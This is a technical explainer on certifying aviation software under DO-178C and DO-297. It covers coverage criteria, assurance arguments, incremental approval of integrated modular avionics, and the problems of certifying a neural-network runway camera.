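This evidence is of little use if it describes a different version of the program from the one on the aircraft, so configuration control applies at every level from D to A. The developer labels each version of every document and file, records problems and changes, and keeps everything needed to rebuild the program exactly, including the right version of the compiler. Approved software can contain known faults. At the end, the developer gives the authority a summary that includes each unresolved problem, its possible effect on safety and the reason for leaving it.

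### What code coverage reveals

In structural coverage analysis, a tool records which parts of the code the tests exercise. DO-178C requires more coverage at higher levels. Level C requires statement coverage, in which the tests run every statement. Level B adds decision coverage, in which every decision comes out both true and false. Level A adds modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC), in which the tests show that each condition within a decision can change the outcome by itself.

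Suppose the software shows runway guidance if the pilot has switched the function on and the camera's position agrees with either GPS or the instrument landing system (ILS):

show guidance = switched on AND (GPS agrees OR ILS agrees)

The three conditions have eight possible combinations, but four tests are enough for MC/DC.

| Test | Switched on | GPS agrees | ILS agrees | Show guidance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
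| 1 | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| 2 | No | Yes | No | No |
| 3 | Yes | No | No | No |
| 4 | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |

Tests 1 and 2 differ only in the pilot's switch, and the outcome changes, so the switch has an effect by itself. Tests 1 and 3 show the same for GPS, and tests 3 and 4 for the ILS. LDRA, another supplier of testing tools, says a decision with n conditions needs at least n + 1 tests, while testing every combination takes 2ⁿ. With ten conditions, that is at least 11 tests instead of 1,024.

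Test 1 alone could achieve statement coverage, and tests 1 and 2 together achieve decision coverage. Suppose the programmer reversed the ILS check, so that the software treats disagreement as agreement. The program would still pass tests 1 and 2, but it would fail test 3 because it would show the pilot guidance that neither GPS nor the ILS supported.

Coverage cannot reveal code that the programmer forgot to write. If the program checked only the pilot's switch, its decision would have a single condition, and tests 1 and 2 would achieve full coverage under all three criteria. Only a test based on the requirement for a cross-check would expose the omission. According to the FAA guide, DO-178C now states explicitly that tests used for coverage must trace to requirements, so a developer cannot just look at an untested line and write a test that runs it.

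If some code remains untested after the tests have covered every requirement, the testers may have missed a case, or the code may do something useful that is missing from the requirements. It may also be deactivated code, which the developer included on purpose for another version of the aircraft, or it may have no purpose. Mobility Engineering Technology's *Ensuring the Compliance of Avionics Software with DO-178C* gives the example of code left over when a programmer changed approach.

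Useless code matters because it may run in circumstances that the requirements did not anticipate. Rushby therefore sees three purposes in MC/DC. It makes testing thorough, helps to find unreachable code, and forces the developer to write detailed requirements, since tests based on vague ones would not reach every branch.

### The argument behind the objectives

DO-178C lists many objectives but gives few reasons why meeting them is enough. *Explicate '78* (Holloway and Graydon, 2018), written by NASA researchers for the FAA, reconstructs that reasoning as an assurance case, a structured argument that supports a claim with evidence.

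The claim at level D is that the software performs its intended function at an acceptable level of safety. The main argument for this claim is that the high-level requirements properly reflect the system requirements for the software, and that the compiled program properly implements the high-level requirements. A separate argument covers the reasons for confidence in this evidence, such as adequate planning, test coverage, configuration management and quality assurance.

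Higher software levels mostly strengthen the argument for confidence. Holloway and Graydon include low-level requirements, structural coverage and independent checks in that argument, along with every difference between levels A and B. On their reading, a level A developer makes essentially the same claim about the product as a level B developer, but has stronger grounds for believing it.

Holloway and Graydon accept evidence that software is correct as support for the claim that it is safe, provided that the requirements already include everything necessary for safety. The system safety assessment, which is outside DO-178C, is meant to ensure this, and they remark that some critics seem unaware of this division of work. If the assessment assigns the wrong software level or overlooks a hazard, a developer can meet every DO-178C objective and still produce unsafe software.

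Holloway and Graydon also looked for the reasons behind individual objectives, and often found none. For example, level D requires three checks on the high-level requirements and level C requires three more, but neither DO-178C nor its supporting document explains the difference. Committee members had generally agreed that nearly all the objectives were necessary, but they had not agreed on why, and they agreed even less on which objectives belonged at which level. Holloway and Graydon consider the overall argument reasonable in the abstract, but think the evidence can't be judged adequate or inadequate without the details of an actual product.

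Their work contributed to a proposed alternative called the Overarching Properties, which began with an FAA workshop in December 2015. Holloway (2019), in *Understanding the Overarching Properties*, describes three properties that should together justify approval of a product:

- **Intent:** the written description of what the product should do is correct and complete, compared with what the people responsible for it, including safety engineers and regulators, need.
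- **Correctness:** the product does what that description requires under foreseeable operating conditions.
- **Innocuity:** any part of the product that the description does not require has no unacceptable effect on safety.

Most DO-178C evidence supports Correctness, while the search for extraneous code supports Innocuity. Intent depends heavily on work outside DO-178C. The properties do not prescribe requirements documents or coverage measurements, so they could suit products built by other methods. A developer would still need a safety assessment, an assurance level and a defined process.

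The hard part is deciding whether a product has the properties. Case studies in 2018 found deficiencies in two approaches to writing general criteria, and the working group turned to requiring an explicit argument for each product. Holloway also says that the three properties are assumed to be sufficient, which nobody has conclusively demonstrated. *From Skepticism to Understanding* (2025), a NASA paper, reports growing recognition of the properties but warns that misconceptions, such as the belief that they are too abstract to be practical, may slow their adoption.

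### The record in service

Rushby wrote in 2011 that nobody had attributed a crash in passenger service to a software error. Software had also prevented crashes. Warning systems that compare the aircraft's position with a terrain map had largely eliminated accidents in which disoriented pilots flew a sound aircraft into the ground. These accidents had previously caused half of all aviation deaths.

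Software had played a part in one accident with serious injuries and several lesser incidents. Rushby concluded that essentially all failures of flight software came from faulty requirements and none from programming errors. He based this on incident reports and anecdotal evidence, since companies do not publish their internal data. This pattern is also what we would expect if DO-178C's checks work, because they compare the code with its requirements much more closely than the requirements with the real world.

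On 7 October 2008, a Qantas Airbus A330 cruising near Western Australia suddenly pitched nose-down twice, injuring more than 100 people. One of its three air-data units was sending brief false spikes in the angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. When the flight-control computers detected a spike, they used an earlier value for 1.2 seconds. If another spike was present when that time ran out, they could treat it as real and push the nose down. The flaw was in the specified algorithm, whose designers had not anticipated spikes with that timing.

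Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed, one flown by Lion Air in October 2018 and one by Ethiopian Airlines in March 2019, killing 346 people in total. A function called MCAS pushed the aircraft's nose down when the angle of attack appeared too high, and it used one sensor at a time. In both accidents the sensor in use gave a false high reading, and MCAS pushed the nose down repeatedly while the pilots struggled to raise it.

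MCAS did what its requirements described. In its safety assessment, Boeing had graded an unintended activation in normal flight as major because it assumed pilots would quickly recognise and counter it. The rule that no single failure may cause a catastrophe did not apply to major failure conditions, so the design could depend on one sensor. In terms of the Overarching Properties, MCAS had Correctness but lacked Intent. More thorough testing of the code against the same requirements would not have prevented the accidents.

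Before the 737 MAX crashes, New Electronics' *Meeting critical aerospace requirements with DO-178B* reported the argument that the standard had been remarkably successful because no accident had been "solely attributed to software". That statement is still defensible because sensors, pilots' responses and the safety assessment also contributed to the two crashes. But "solely" sets a very demanding test for blaming software, and an error in a requirement can endanger passengers as much as an error in the code.

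### Whether level A corresponds to 10⁻⁹

The limit for catastrophic failure conditions is 100 times stricter than for hazardous ones, but moving from level B to level A adds only two objectives and more independent checks. Nobody has measured how much these additions reduce the failure rate. Rushby calls this a conundrum because the objectives all concern correctness, and it is unclear why more evidence of correctness should make software suitable where failures must be rarer.

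His answer uses the probability of perfection, as Littlewood and Strigini do. Let Pₙ be the probability that the program is imperfect, and P_f the probability that it fails if it is imperfect. Then

P(failure) ≤ Pₙ × P_f

More evidence of correctness should reduce Pₙ, and therefore the probability of failure. Aircraft certification in effect sets P_f to 1 by assuming that an imperfect program will fail, so the probability of failure depends only on Pₙ. For level A software to achieve 10⁻⁹ on this basis, the chance that a program was imperfect would have to be no more than about one in a billion.

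Rushby doubts that the process achieves this. The software involved in the known incidents had flown far less than a billion hours, so he suggests that the failure rate of recent software may be around 10⁻⁷ per hour, or worse. Aircraft software also goes through extensive whole-system testing, for which developers take no credit under DO-178B. If this testing brings P_f below 10⁻³, the development process may be achieving only about 10⁻⁴ for Pₙ. These are rough estimates, and Rushby simplifies by treating failures per hour like failures per use. They show how the service record could be good even if the process fell far short of 10⁻⁹.

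Defenders of DO-178C can reply that it omits failure rates by design, as Pai notes, and that decades of service suggest the result is acceptable. Rushby agrees that the approach seems to work well, but argues that nobody knows exactly how well, or why. He also credits other factors, including careful accident investigation, slow changes in aircraft design and long experience at the few companies that build these systems. He worried that outsourcing software to companies without that experience would weaken some of these protections.

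This uncertainty makes it difficult to replace any part of the process. A developer may propose an alternative method, and the FAA guide notes that DO-178C now suggests an assurance case as one way to justify it. The alternative must serve the intent of the objective it replaces, but DO-178C seldom records that intent. For example, the authority might accept another form of thorough testing in place of MC/DC without noticing that the process had lost its means of forcing developers to write detailed requirements and of exposing unreachable code.

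## Integrating software step by step and reusing earlier approvals

Developers build aircraft software from parts, often from several companies, and test it as they put the parts together. Under certain conditions, an authority can accept a part before the rest of the system exists, and the part can keep that acceptance when the parts around it change.

### From single functions to the target computer

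DO-178C distinguishes three kinds of test. Low-level tests check individual functions. Software integration tests check that the functions work together. Hardware/software integration tests run the program on the target computer, which the aircraft will carry. The errors listed below for the two kinds of integration test come from *Software Integration Testing*, a page by Parasoft, which supplies testing tools.

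| Test | Errors to find | Example in the runway camera system |
|---|---|---|
| Low-level | Wrong calculations, loops or decisions; poor handling of bad inputs | The counter withdraws guidance after nine images without a position instead of eight |
| Software integration | Wrong starting values, wrongly passed parameters, corrupted shared data, events in the wrong order | One function gives the runway's corners in pixels of the resized image, and the next reads them as pixels of the full image |
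| Hardware/software integration | Missed deadlines, competition for a data bus, stack overflow, wrong response to a power interruption | Each image takes 120 milliseconds to process, but a new one arrives every 100 |

Low-level tests would not reveal the confusion over pixels, because each function meets its own requirements. The delay might not appear until the program runs on the aircraft's processor, which may be slower than the developer's.

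### Accepting a shared computer in steps

In a federated design, each aircraft function has its own computer. *Handbook for Real-Time Operating Systems Integration and Component Integration Considerations* (Krodel and Romanski, 2008) explains that integration was fairly straightforward in these designs, with engineers compiling the program, linking it and loading it onto its computer. Many newer aircraft use integrated modular avionics (IMA), in which several functions share a platform of computer hardware and an operating system. The program for each function, or part of one, is called an application. Different companies may supply the applications and the platform.

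Sharing a computer creates new hazards. One failed platform can disable several functions, and one application can take processor time or memory that another needs. The main guidance for these systems is DO-297 (ED-124 in Europe), published in 2005. The FAA recognised it in *Integrated Modular Avionics Development, Verification, Integration, and Approval Using RTCA/DO-297* (2013), and EASA did so in *AMC 20-170* (2018). The FAA's *Integrated Modular Avionics (IMA)*, a draft replacement for its 2013 circular, came out for comment on 4 May 2026, according to ARSA (2026), the trade association for aircraft repair stations. Under the draft, the safety work is mainly meant to show that functions on a shared computer are as well isolated as they would be in separate boxes.

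DO-297 divides the work into six tasks. At each one, the authority can give credit, which means accepting evidence that a part meets certain objectives, and later tasks can build on that evidence. The draft lets applicants divide the work differently if they still meet all the objectives.

| Task | What the developer shows | Credit for later work |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Module or platform | The shared resources and protections work as documented | Application suppliers can rely on them without repeating the platform's own tests |
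| 2. Application | The application does its job within a stated share of time and memory | Its functional tests still count when other applications join it |
| 3. System | All the applications together stay within the platform's limits | The aircraft manufacturer can install the system much like conventional equipment |
| 4. Aircraft | The system works with the aircraft's actual sensors, controls and displays | The evidence supports approval of the aircraft |
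| 5. Change | The changed and affected parts meet their requirements again | Unaffected parts keep their credit |
| 6. Reuse | The earlier evidence suits the new project | The new project can omit some reviews and tests |

Credit toward a certification objective can be partial. For example, a platform supplier can test that the operating system enforces memory limits, but cannot know whether a future application will fit within them, so someone has to finish that objective in a later task. Krodel and Romanski therefore recommend that each company hand over, with its evidence, a list of commitments that includes its assumptions, restrictions and unfinished objectives.

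The most important of these commitments is the usage domain, an exhaustive list of conditions that users must meet for the module to keep its documented characteristics. It includes configuration settings and rules of use. An application supplier shows at task 2 that its own application meets these conditions, and the system integrator shows at task 3 that the full set of applications does.

A platform supplier can also obtain a technical standard order authorisation, by which the FAA approves a piece of equipment separately from any particular aircraft. This gives formal credit for task 1 but does not establish that the platform suits a given aircraft. The company seeking approval for the installation is still responsible for integrating the platform properly.

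### Partitioning in memory and time

Memory partitioning gives each application its own region of memory. The operating system sets the boundaries in the processor's memory management unit, a circuit that blocks any attempt to read or write outside the permitted region. Time partitioning gives each application fixed windows in a repeating schedule. When a window ends, the operating system stops that application, finished or not, and starts the next, so an application caught in an endless loop can't use the other applications' time. ARINC 653, an industry specification, defines a standard interface between this kind of operating system and its applications.

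Suppose a fuel-monitoring application passed its tests with 30 milliseconds of processor time in every 100 and a fixed region of memory. If another application on the same platform changes but the fuel monitor is still guaranteed the same time and memory, its test results remain valid because it runs under the same conditions. DO-297 calls a system composable if adding an application does not invalidate any verified requirement of the existing applications.

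The original tests need to have used the same limits. An application tested alone on an idle computer might have used 50 milliseconds without anyone noticing. Krodel and Romanski recommend that the supplier and the integrator agree on the minimum resources the application needs and test it with those resources.

The FAA considers partitioning robust if it maintains isolation in all circumstances, including hardware failures and design errors. Configuration files set the memory boundaries, time windows and communication paths, so a wrong number in a file can break the isolation between two applications even if neither has a fault. The draft circular treats these files as software and assigns them the same assurance level as the component that uses them.

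Partitioning does not check whether the data sent between applications is correct. If a navigation application sends a wrong position over a permitted channel, the display application will show it. The FAA accordingly says that developers can verify applications independently, except where the applications depend on each other's functions. Adding an application can also change the traffic on shared data buses, so Krodel and Romanski advise measuring that traffic again.

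### Reusing a component in another aircraft

An operating system or communication library may be useful on many aircraft, but before 2004 the FAA had no procedure for transferring accepted software evidence directly between companies. It introduced one in *Reusable Software Components* (2004), a circular written for DO-178B, the predecessor of DO-178C.

For each DO-178B objective, the component's developer states whether it seeks full, partial or no credit, what it assumes about the component's use, and what work remains. An objective earns full credit only if the company using the component has nothing left to do for it. If tests remain, it earns only partial credit, even if the developer lists them in detail.

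The FAA issues an acceptance letter only after it has approved a first product containing the component. If no new safety or performance concerns arise, later projects can use the unchanged component within the letter's limits without another FAA review of its data. They must still test it with their own hardware and software, including its timing, memory use and response to abnormal inputs. They must also compare its requirements with those of the new system, which the component's developer could not have known.

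Reuse also spreads faults, so the developer must keep a list of everyone using the component and share reports of problems in service. If the FAA orders a correction to any system that contains the component, the component may lose its reusable status everywhere. The procedure was little used at first. Jeppesen (2009), a supplier of navigation charts, reported that its letter for an electronic-charts component was only the second the FAA had issued in five years.

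### Deciding what a change affects

The letter does not cover a modified component. Engineers carry out a change impact analysis to find out how much of the earlier evidence still applies. They follow the trace links from the changed item to related requirements, code and tests. They also look for effects that these links may not show, such as changes in memory use, timing, data flow, compiler settings or the protection between partitions. Engineers use the results to list the tests they must write or repeat, including regression tests, which check that a change has not broken something that used to work.

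The 2004 circular gives examples of changes that could harm safety, including those that leave less than 5% of memory or less than 10% of processor time spare, and those that require redoing more than half of the coverage analysis for the data and control links between components.

Suppose an approved computer hosts a fuel monitor and a flight-plan display, and a manufacturer wants to add a warning for pilots who line up with the wrong runway. The new application is ordinary software that compares the aircraft's GPS position with a runway database. The computer has what the FAA calls an "open" authorisation, which allows further applications. If the authorisation were "closed", the manufacturer would have to treat the computer as a finished piece of equipment.

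In each 100-millisecond cycle, the fuel monitor has 30 milliseconds and the display has 35. The new application needs 20, which leaves 15% of the cycle spare. The two existing applications use 400 of the computer's 512 megabytes of memory. The new one needs 60, which leaves 52, or about 10%. Both margins are above the levels in the FAA's examples.

| Part | Work needed | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware and operating system | No repeat of their own tests | They have not changed, and the new application respects the usage domain |
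| Fuel monitor | No repeat of its functional tests | It keeps the same time, memory and inputs |
| Flight-plan display | None if the warning is only a sound; otherwise, tests of the changed and affected parts | Showing the warning on the display would require new code |
| New application | All DO-178C objectives for its level, then tests on the computer within its 20 milliseconds | It has no earlier evidence |
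| Configuration files | Review and testing of the new version | They now contain another time window, memory region and set of data paths |
| Whole computer | Tests of timing, bus traffic, partitioning and fault monitoring | The applications share these resources |
| Aircraft | Updated safety assessment, installation checks, and ground or flight tests as needed | The aircraft has a new function with its own failure conditions |

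The saving depends on the unused time. If the new application needed 40 milliseconds, the integrator would have to take at least five milliseconds from another application. The fuel monitor might still work with 25 milliseconds, but it was tested with 30, so its supplier would have to reanalyse the timing and repeat the affected tests.

### What changes when the component is learned

This reasoning is sound if the interface specifications record everything one part needs from another, the platform isolates the parts, and an accepted part still behaves as it did when the authority accepted it. Suppose the manufacturer replaces the GPS-based warning with the runway camera and its neural network.

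Isolation is the easiest of these conditions to meet. Partitioning limits a network's time and memory just as it limits any other application's. A typical image network also performs the same calculations on every image, so its running time may be easier to predict than a heavily branching program's. The fuel monitor's tests remain valid for the same reasons as before.

Stable behaviour holds as long as the network stays frozen, but developers will want to retrain it, perhaps because it often misses runways in rain. When a programmer corrects an ordinary function, the trace links show which other functions use it. Retraining instead adjusts parameters that the network uses for every image. If the parameters θ change by a small amount Δθ, the output for an image x changes by approximately

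h(x; θ + Δθ) − h(x; θ) ≈ ∇h(x; θ) · Δθ

where ∇h measures how sensitive the output is to each parameter. This product is rarely exactly zero, so training on rainy images also alters the outputs for sunny ones. Most of these alterations may be tiny, but where the network was barely confident enough to report a runway, a tiny alteration can turn a detection into a miss.

A better average can hide such losses. Suppose the old network misses the runway in 100 of 10,000 test images and the retrained one misses it in 80. The retrained network might have corrected 70 of the old errors and introduced 50 new ones, all at one airport where the old network worked well. No trace link connects the rainy images to that airport, so a change impact analysis cannot justify testing only in rain.

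The network's earlier approval therefore cannot carry over piece by piece to a retrained version. SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation of the draft aviation standard for machine learning, also treats a deployed model as a whole. It classes a model as either correct and qualified or incorrect and not qualified, although a qualified model may have known problems on record. Credit for the computer, the operating system and the unchanged conventional code can remain valid after retraining.

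Testing the whole network again may take less work than it sounds, because developers can run it on stored, labelled images without new flights. But if they test many retrained versions on the same images and keep the best, the result will overstate its performance, since they have in effect selected a network to suit those images. They need fresh images for the final test. Developers could also leave the accepted network unchanged and train a second one for rain, with conventional software choosing between them. That preserves the first network's behaviour in dry weather, provided the software detects rain reliably.

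Replacing the camera causes a different problem, because the network's behaviour can change without any change to its code or parameters. The new camera may meet the written interface specification, with the same resolution, image format and frame rate, yet produce slightly different colours, blur or glare. The network was trained on the old camera's images, so it may do worse on the new ones. A GPS receiver's specification can state its accuracy in metres, but nobody has an equally complete way to specify how closely new images must resemble the training images.

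The existing rules require engineers to consider changes in hardware and environment, so a careful analysis would flag the new camera. It is harder to decide how much of the old evidence still applies. If an airline had recorded 30,000 approaches without a false position to support a rate of one in 10,000, it might have to start again. It could save some of that work by flying both cameras side by side and showing that the network's outputs agree, but rare conditions might not occur during the comparison.

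Interface specifications can also omit the pattern of a network's errors, even though other software depends on it. Suppose the old network falsely detects a runway in one image in 100, and these errors are independent. A filter accepts a runway only after detections in three successive images, so a false runway gets through about once in a million images, or once in 28 hours at ten images a second. A retrained network makes half as many false detections, one in 200 images, but they come in runs of ten because it misclassifies certain roads as runways. A run starts about once in 2,000 images and always passes the filter, so with the same filter the system now accepts a false runway about every three minutes.

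Developers could reduce this risk by adding the permitted length and frequency of such runs to the interface specification and measuring both after each retraining, but that would cover only the patterns they had thought of. Conventional software can have hidden dependencies too, and the FAA's reuse circular requires integrators to look for side effects in the data that components exchange. But each retraining of a network can create new error patterns that no engineer chose.

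### Two meanings of "incremental"

In DO-297, "incremental" refers to building and approving one system in stages. The authority accepts the platform, then an application, then the combination, and bases each acceptance on evidence about that part.

"Incremental" can also describe how regulators gradually allow a new technology, starting with uses where failures do little harm. The FAA's 2024 roadmap for AI favours this approach, and the draft standard limits where the technology may be used by excluding the two most demanding assurance levels. This meaning is easy to confuse with how a system is built, which is what SAE International and EUROCAE are referring to when they describe the draft as requiring an "incremental and cautious approach for integration at the system level".

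Under DO-297, success in a low-risk use does not count as credit towards a more dangerous one. A runway camera may have advised pilots for five years without causing harm partly because the pilots ignored its mistakes. To use the same network for automatic landing, a developer would need a new safety assessment and evidence suited to a higher assurance level.

Recordings from the advisory years could still supply a measured error rate, but that rate would apply only to the network version and camera type used on those flights. A developer who retrained the network every year for five years would have only one year of evidence for the latest version.

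## Where the rules for software stop fitting a trained network

To certify the runway camera as ordinary software, a developer would have to put its network through the whole DO-178C process, from written requirements to coverage measurements. Some steps work unchanged. Others are impossible for a network, or can be completed easily without showing anything about how the network behaves.

SAE International and EUROCAE formed a joint working group on AI in 2019, which began by looking for gaps between existing standards and machine learning. SAE International's *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems* (2021), a "statement of concerns" numbered AIR6988 (ER-022 in Europe), compares the standards for software, hardware and systems with the way engineers typically develop machine learning. It was the first systematic gap analysis by the bodies that write the standards, though the Aerospace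 Vehicle Systems Institute had documented similar problems a year earlier. *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, by Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, reports AIR6988's conclusion that traditional development assurance is not sufficient on its own. The concerns include gaps in the training data, unintended behaviour that is hard to predict, and designs that people cannot interpret.

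### Requirements without a definition of a runway

Developers can still write high-level requirements for a network in words. For the runway camera, these might specify the airports, the minimum visibility and the largest acceptable position error. Dmitriev, Schumann and Holzapfel (2022), in *Toward Certification of Machine-Learning Systems for Low Criticality Airborne Applications*, see no obstacle to reviewing such requirements in the usual way.

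The difficulty starts with the low-level requirements. To guide a programmer, they would have to define a runway in terms of pixels, which nobody can do. A rule such as "a pale shape with two long edges that converge" would match many roads and miss a runway under snow.

Example images take the place of the missing definition. In *Runway Sign Classifier*, Dmitriev, Schumann and colleagues (2023) built a system that reads airport signs, and they treated its image sets as requirements. They specified in words what the sets had to contain, including three named airports, four kinds of weather, four times of day and several ranges of distance. They then tagged each image with its conditions so that a tool could link every written requirement to the matching images and count them. Of the 552 images in one set, 228 were in fair weather and 48 were in snow.

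The tags make the data traceable, but they do not show that 48 snowy images are enough. Using the data as the requirements also risks circularity. If labellers often mark a paved area before the runway as part of the runway, a network that repeats the mistake still meets those requirements. Developers need written requirements that are independent of the data so that they can recognise bad data.

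### Parameters with no requirement behind them

Dmitriev, Schumann and Holzapfel propose using the trained network as the low-level requirements. Existing guidance already allows something similar for software developed from mathematical models. A network consists of simple arithmetic, so programmers can turn it into code and check the code against these requirements by confirming that it gives the same results.

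The link from the network up to its requirements does not. A typical artificial neuron calculates

a = max(0, w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b)

where the x values are its inputs, and training sets the weights w and the constant b. If a reviewer asks why w₃ is 0.27, the only answer is that this value helped to reduce the average error on the training images. It does not implement any particular requirement.

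The 2021 survey *Certification of embedded systems based on Machine Learning* concludes that tracing cannot show that a learned component's implementation is complete.

Tracing also cannot reveal behaviour that has no requirement. Suppose every airport in the training data has bright approach lights, and the network has come to depend on them. If a designer had chosen this dependence, it would be a derived requirement, and the developer would have to report it to the safety engineers. Because no one chose it, there may be no one who knows to report it.

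Treating the weights as data does not avoid the problem. DO-178C allows a program to read settings from a separate file, but the developer must then verify all the behaviour that results from the file's contents. Dmitriev and colleagues consider such verification practical for a small set of values but impossible for a large network.

### Full coverage from a single image

A network's code consists mostly of loops that multiply and add, and it runs the same way for every image. Bezzecchi and colleagues point out that a single test case can achieve 100% coverage. The main decision in the code is whether a neuron's sum is above zero, and one image will normally produce both outcomes somewhere among the thousands of neurons that share the same line of code.

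Replacing all the weights with random numbers would make the network useless, but the code would stay the same and one image would still execute all of it. Code coverage is therefore the same for a trained network as for an untrained one, and the same for 10,000 sunny images as for 10,000 varied ones. In conventional software, untested lines can point testers to gaps in their tests, but a network has no untested lines after the first image. Researchers have proposed other measures based on the activity inside the network, but these are not part of DO-178C.

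### Testing in place of review

People can review a network's written requirements, image labels, overall structure and test results, but they cannot judge whether the design is accurate by reading its weights. Dmitriev and colleagues used tests, instead of the review normally used under DO-178C, to show that the sign classifier's design complied with its requirements.

Replacing design review with testing removes a safeguard. In conventional software, reviews and tests may each catch mistakes that the other misses. For a network, both kinds of evidence come from the same test images. If those images include no wet runways at dusk, there is no separate design review that might reveal a weakness in those conditions.

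The rules for the supporting processes (planning, configuration control and quality assurance) fit a trained network best because they depend little on the technology. Dmitriev, Schumann and Holzapfel conclude that developers can carry out these processes for a network at any assurance level, and that a network can meet every objective at level D. It can do so because level D leaves out the objectives a network would fail, those for low-level requirements and structural coverage. The FAA has agreed on a means of compliance for a level D network from Collins Aerospace that suggests cruising altitudes to pilots.

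Level C is harder to meet. For the sign classifier, Dmitriev, Schumann and colleagues examined 23 objectives that apply at level C but not at level D. They met 14 directly, covered four by testing the network model instead of the compiled program, and relied on the system's architecture for the other five. The table gives examples.

| Level C objective | Usual evidence | Evidence for the sign classifier |
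|---|---|---|
| High-level requirements are verifiable | Review | Review of the written requirements, including those for data |
| Low-level requirements comply with high-level ones | Review and analysis | Tests of the trained networks |
| The compiled program complies with low-level requirements | Tests of the program | Tests of the network models |
| Safety engineers receive derived low-level requirements | A list from the designers | Two different networks and a monitor |
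| Low-level requirements trace to high-level ones | Trace records | Two different networks and a monitor |
| Tests run every statement | Coverage measurements | Two different networks and a monitor |

The two networks have different structures, and different people trained them on images from different flight simulators. A monitor blocks the output if the networks disagree about the type of sign, or if the boxes they draw around it overlap by less than 32% of their combined area. This should catch many errors that only one network makes, but it cannot catch an error that both make, and it does not show what either network has learned. The test results show how closely the boxes agree, but not how often both networks are wrong together.

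### Whether a trained network has a failure probability

A developer who cannot show that a network's design is correct could instead measure how often the network fails. Specialists disagree about whether this makes sense.

In slides from August 2025, the SAE International and EUROCAE working group describes a deployed model as software that is either correct or incorrect, but on the same slide the group calls safety in machine learning "synonymous with performance at thresholds and error acceptance". These statements are compatible if "correct" means that the model meets its requirements and those requirements permit some errors. A network that is allowed to miss one runway in 100 would then be correct if it missed one in 200. But whether the model is correct would depend on a measured error rate, and DO-178C avoids relying on measured error rates for conventional software.

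Confusion about determinism makes the dispute harder to follow. A frozen neural network always gives the same output for the same input, as Pai explains, and a panel of NASA and industry experts listed "All AI is non-deterministic" as a myth, according to Aerospace America's *Myths Busted*. But EUROCAE's working-group page, *WG-114*, attributes "fundamentally non-deterministic qualities" to AI, and *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (2026) argues that neural networks do not satisfy the assumption that the same input always gives the same output. *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* also quotes a more accurate description from an EASA research report, which calls the link between requirements and implementation "statistical rather than deterministic".

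Pai shows how a deterministic network can still have a failure probability. Let I(x) be 1 if the network gives a wrong answer for the input x, and 0 if it gives the right one. If Pr(x) is the probability that x occurs in operation, then

P(failure) = Σ I(x) × Pr(x)

summed over all possible inputs. I(x) is fixed, and chance enters only through the inputs. Over a long series of random inputs, the proportion of wrong answers approaches this probability.

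The probability of failure therefore depends on both the network and the conditions it operates in. Suppose a network misses the runway in 1% of clear images and 20% of foggy ones. If 5% of images are foggy, it misses the runway in about 2% of all images. At an airport where 30% are foggy, the same network misses it in 6.7%. A failure probability means little unless we know how often each condition occurs, so Pai wants the operational design domain to include these frequencies as well as the limits.

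Butler and Finelli reasoned the same way about ordinary software in 1993. They accepted that an extremely low failure rate exists but disputed that anyone could measure it.

*Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) argues that software failures should not be treated as random, because they have causes that only a design change can remove. It adds that measuring them as random failures is technically infeasible and does not help uncover those causes. The point about causes is sound. Engineers cannot tell from an overall miss rate of 2% that about half the misses occur in fog, and they need to know that to improve the system.

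Whether testing can establish an error rate depends on how low the rate is. Littlewood, in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, finds that only relatively modest claims of reliability can be scientifically justified. An error rate of 2% is well within that range, and a few thousand independent images are enough to estimate it. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) describes how such figures can be used on railways. A risk analysis estimates how many people will be on the tracks over a given number of operating hours, and the safety requirements then set the percentage of them that the detector must recognise.

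### Releasing a component with known errors

Known faults in approved conventional software are exceptions, and the developer reports each one. For example, the developer might report that the guidance stays on for an extra tenth of a second after a power interruption. Engineers can then judge whether the fault matters and tell the crew how to avoid it.

The specification for a perception network permits some errors. Pai's requirements for the sign detector, for example, allow it to miss a sign in up to one image in ten. If a network misses the runway in 200 of 10,000 test images, the developer can list all 200 but may be unable to explain most of them. The list is also of limited use to pilots, because the camera will almost never record those exact images again. The developer releases the network if its error rate is within the permitted maximum.

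Conventional certification doesn't require a failure rate for software because it relies on careful development to make Pₙ, the probability in Rushby's formula that a program is imperfect, very small. This argument doesn't work for a perception network because its developer already knows that it is imperfect, so Pₙ is 1. Careful development can still improve the network, but the safety argument has to rest on P_f, the probability that an imperfect program fails, which someone has to measure.

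### Putting the network in the fault tree

The argument for leaving conventional software out of the fault tree is that development assurance should have removed its errors and that no one can measure the rate of any that remain. Neither reason applies to a perception network, because its developers know that errors remain and have measured how often they occur. Leaving the network out would mean assigning zero probability to an event that its developers expect to happen.

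Suppose hardware faults make the camera channel give a false position on one approach in a million, and a GPS cross-check misses one false position in 1,000. If the causes are independent, the fault tree gives 10⁻⁹ per approach, which is the limit for a catastrophic failure condition. Now suppose the network also gives a false position on one approach in 10,000. The total becomes

(10⁻⁶ + 10⁻⁴) × 10⁻³ ≈ 10⁻⁷

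The true risk is about 100 times the limit, although the tree without the network shows a design that just meets it.

Pai therefore includes the network's errors in the fault tree for the sign detector, which he calls "a departure from the conventional practice". He still leaves out logic errors in the ordinary software that uses the detector's output. The same division can apply within the network. DO-178C can deal with mistakes in the code that multiplies and adds, while the error rate covers wrong answers caused by the trained weights.

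One objection to Pai's approach is that the recommended practice for fault trees allows only hardware failures as basic events. Pai replies that the arithmetic works for any event with a probability, and that he uses the tree to set requirements, not to prove that the network meets them. He also expects authorities to require both a numerical target and an assurance level for a learned component, so the number would not replace disciplined development.

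The network error rate that safety engineers enter in a fault tree is valid only for the mix of conditions in which the developer measured it. If an airline adds a foggy airport to its routes, the network's actual error rate may triple without any change to the aircraft, and the engineers will have to recalculate the fault tree.

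## What regulators and the draft standard ask of a learned component

Trust in an error rate depends on the data and methods behind it, so regulators also want evidence of how a developer collected the data, trained the network and tested it. They call this learning assurance. EASA's definition, quoted by Bezzecchi and colleagues, calls for planned and systematic actions to show that the developer has found and corrected errors in the learning process. The constituent must also meet its requirements "at a specified level of performance" and generalise well enough. The part about correcting errors closely follows the definition of development assurance, but the part about performance adds a measured quantity, which DO-178C does not use.

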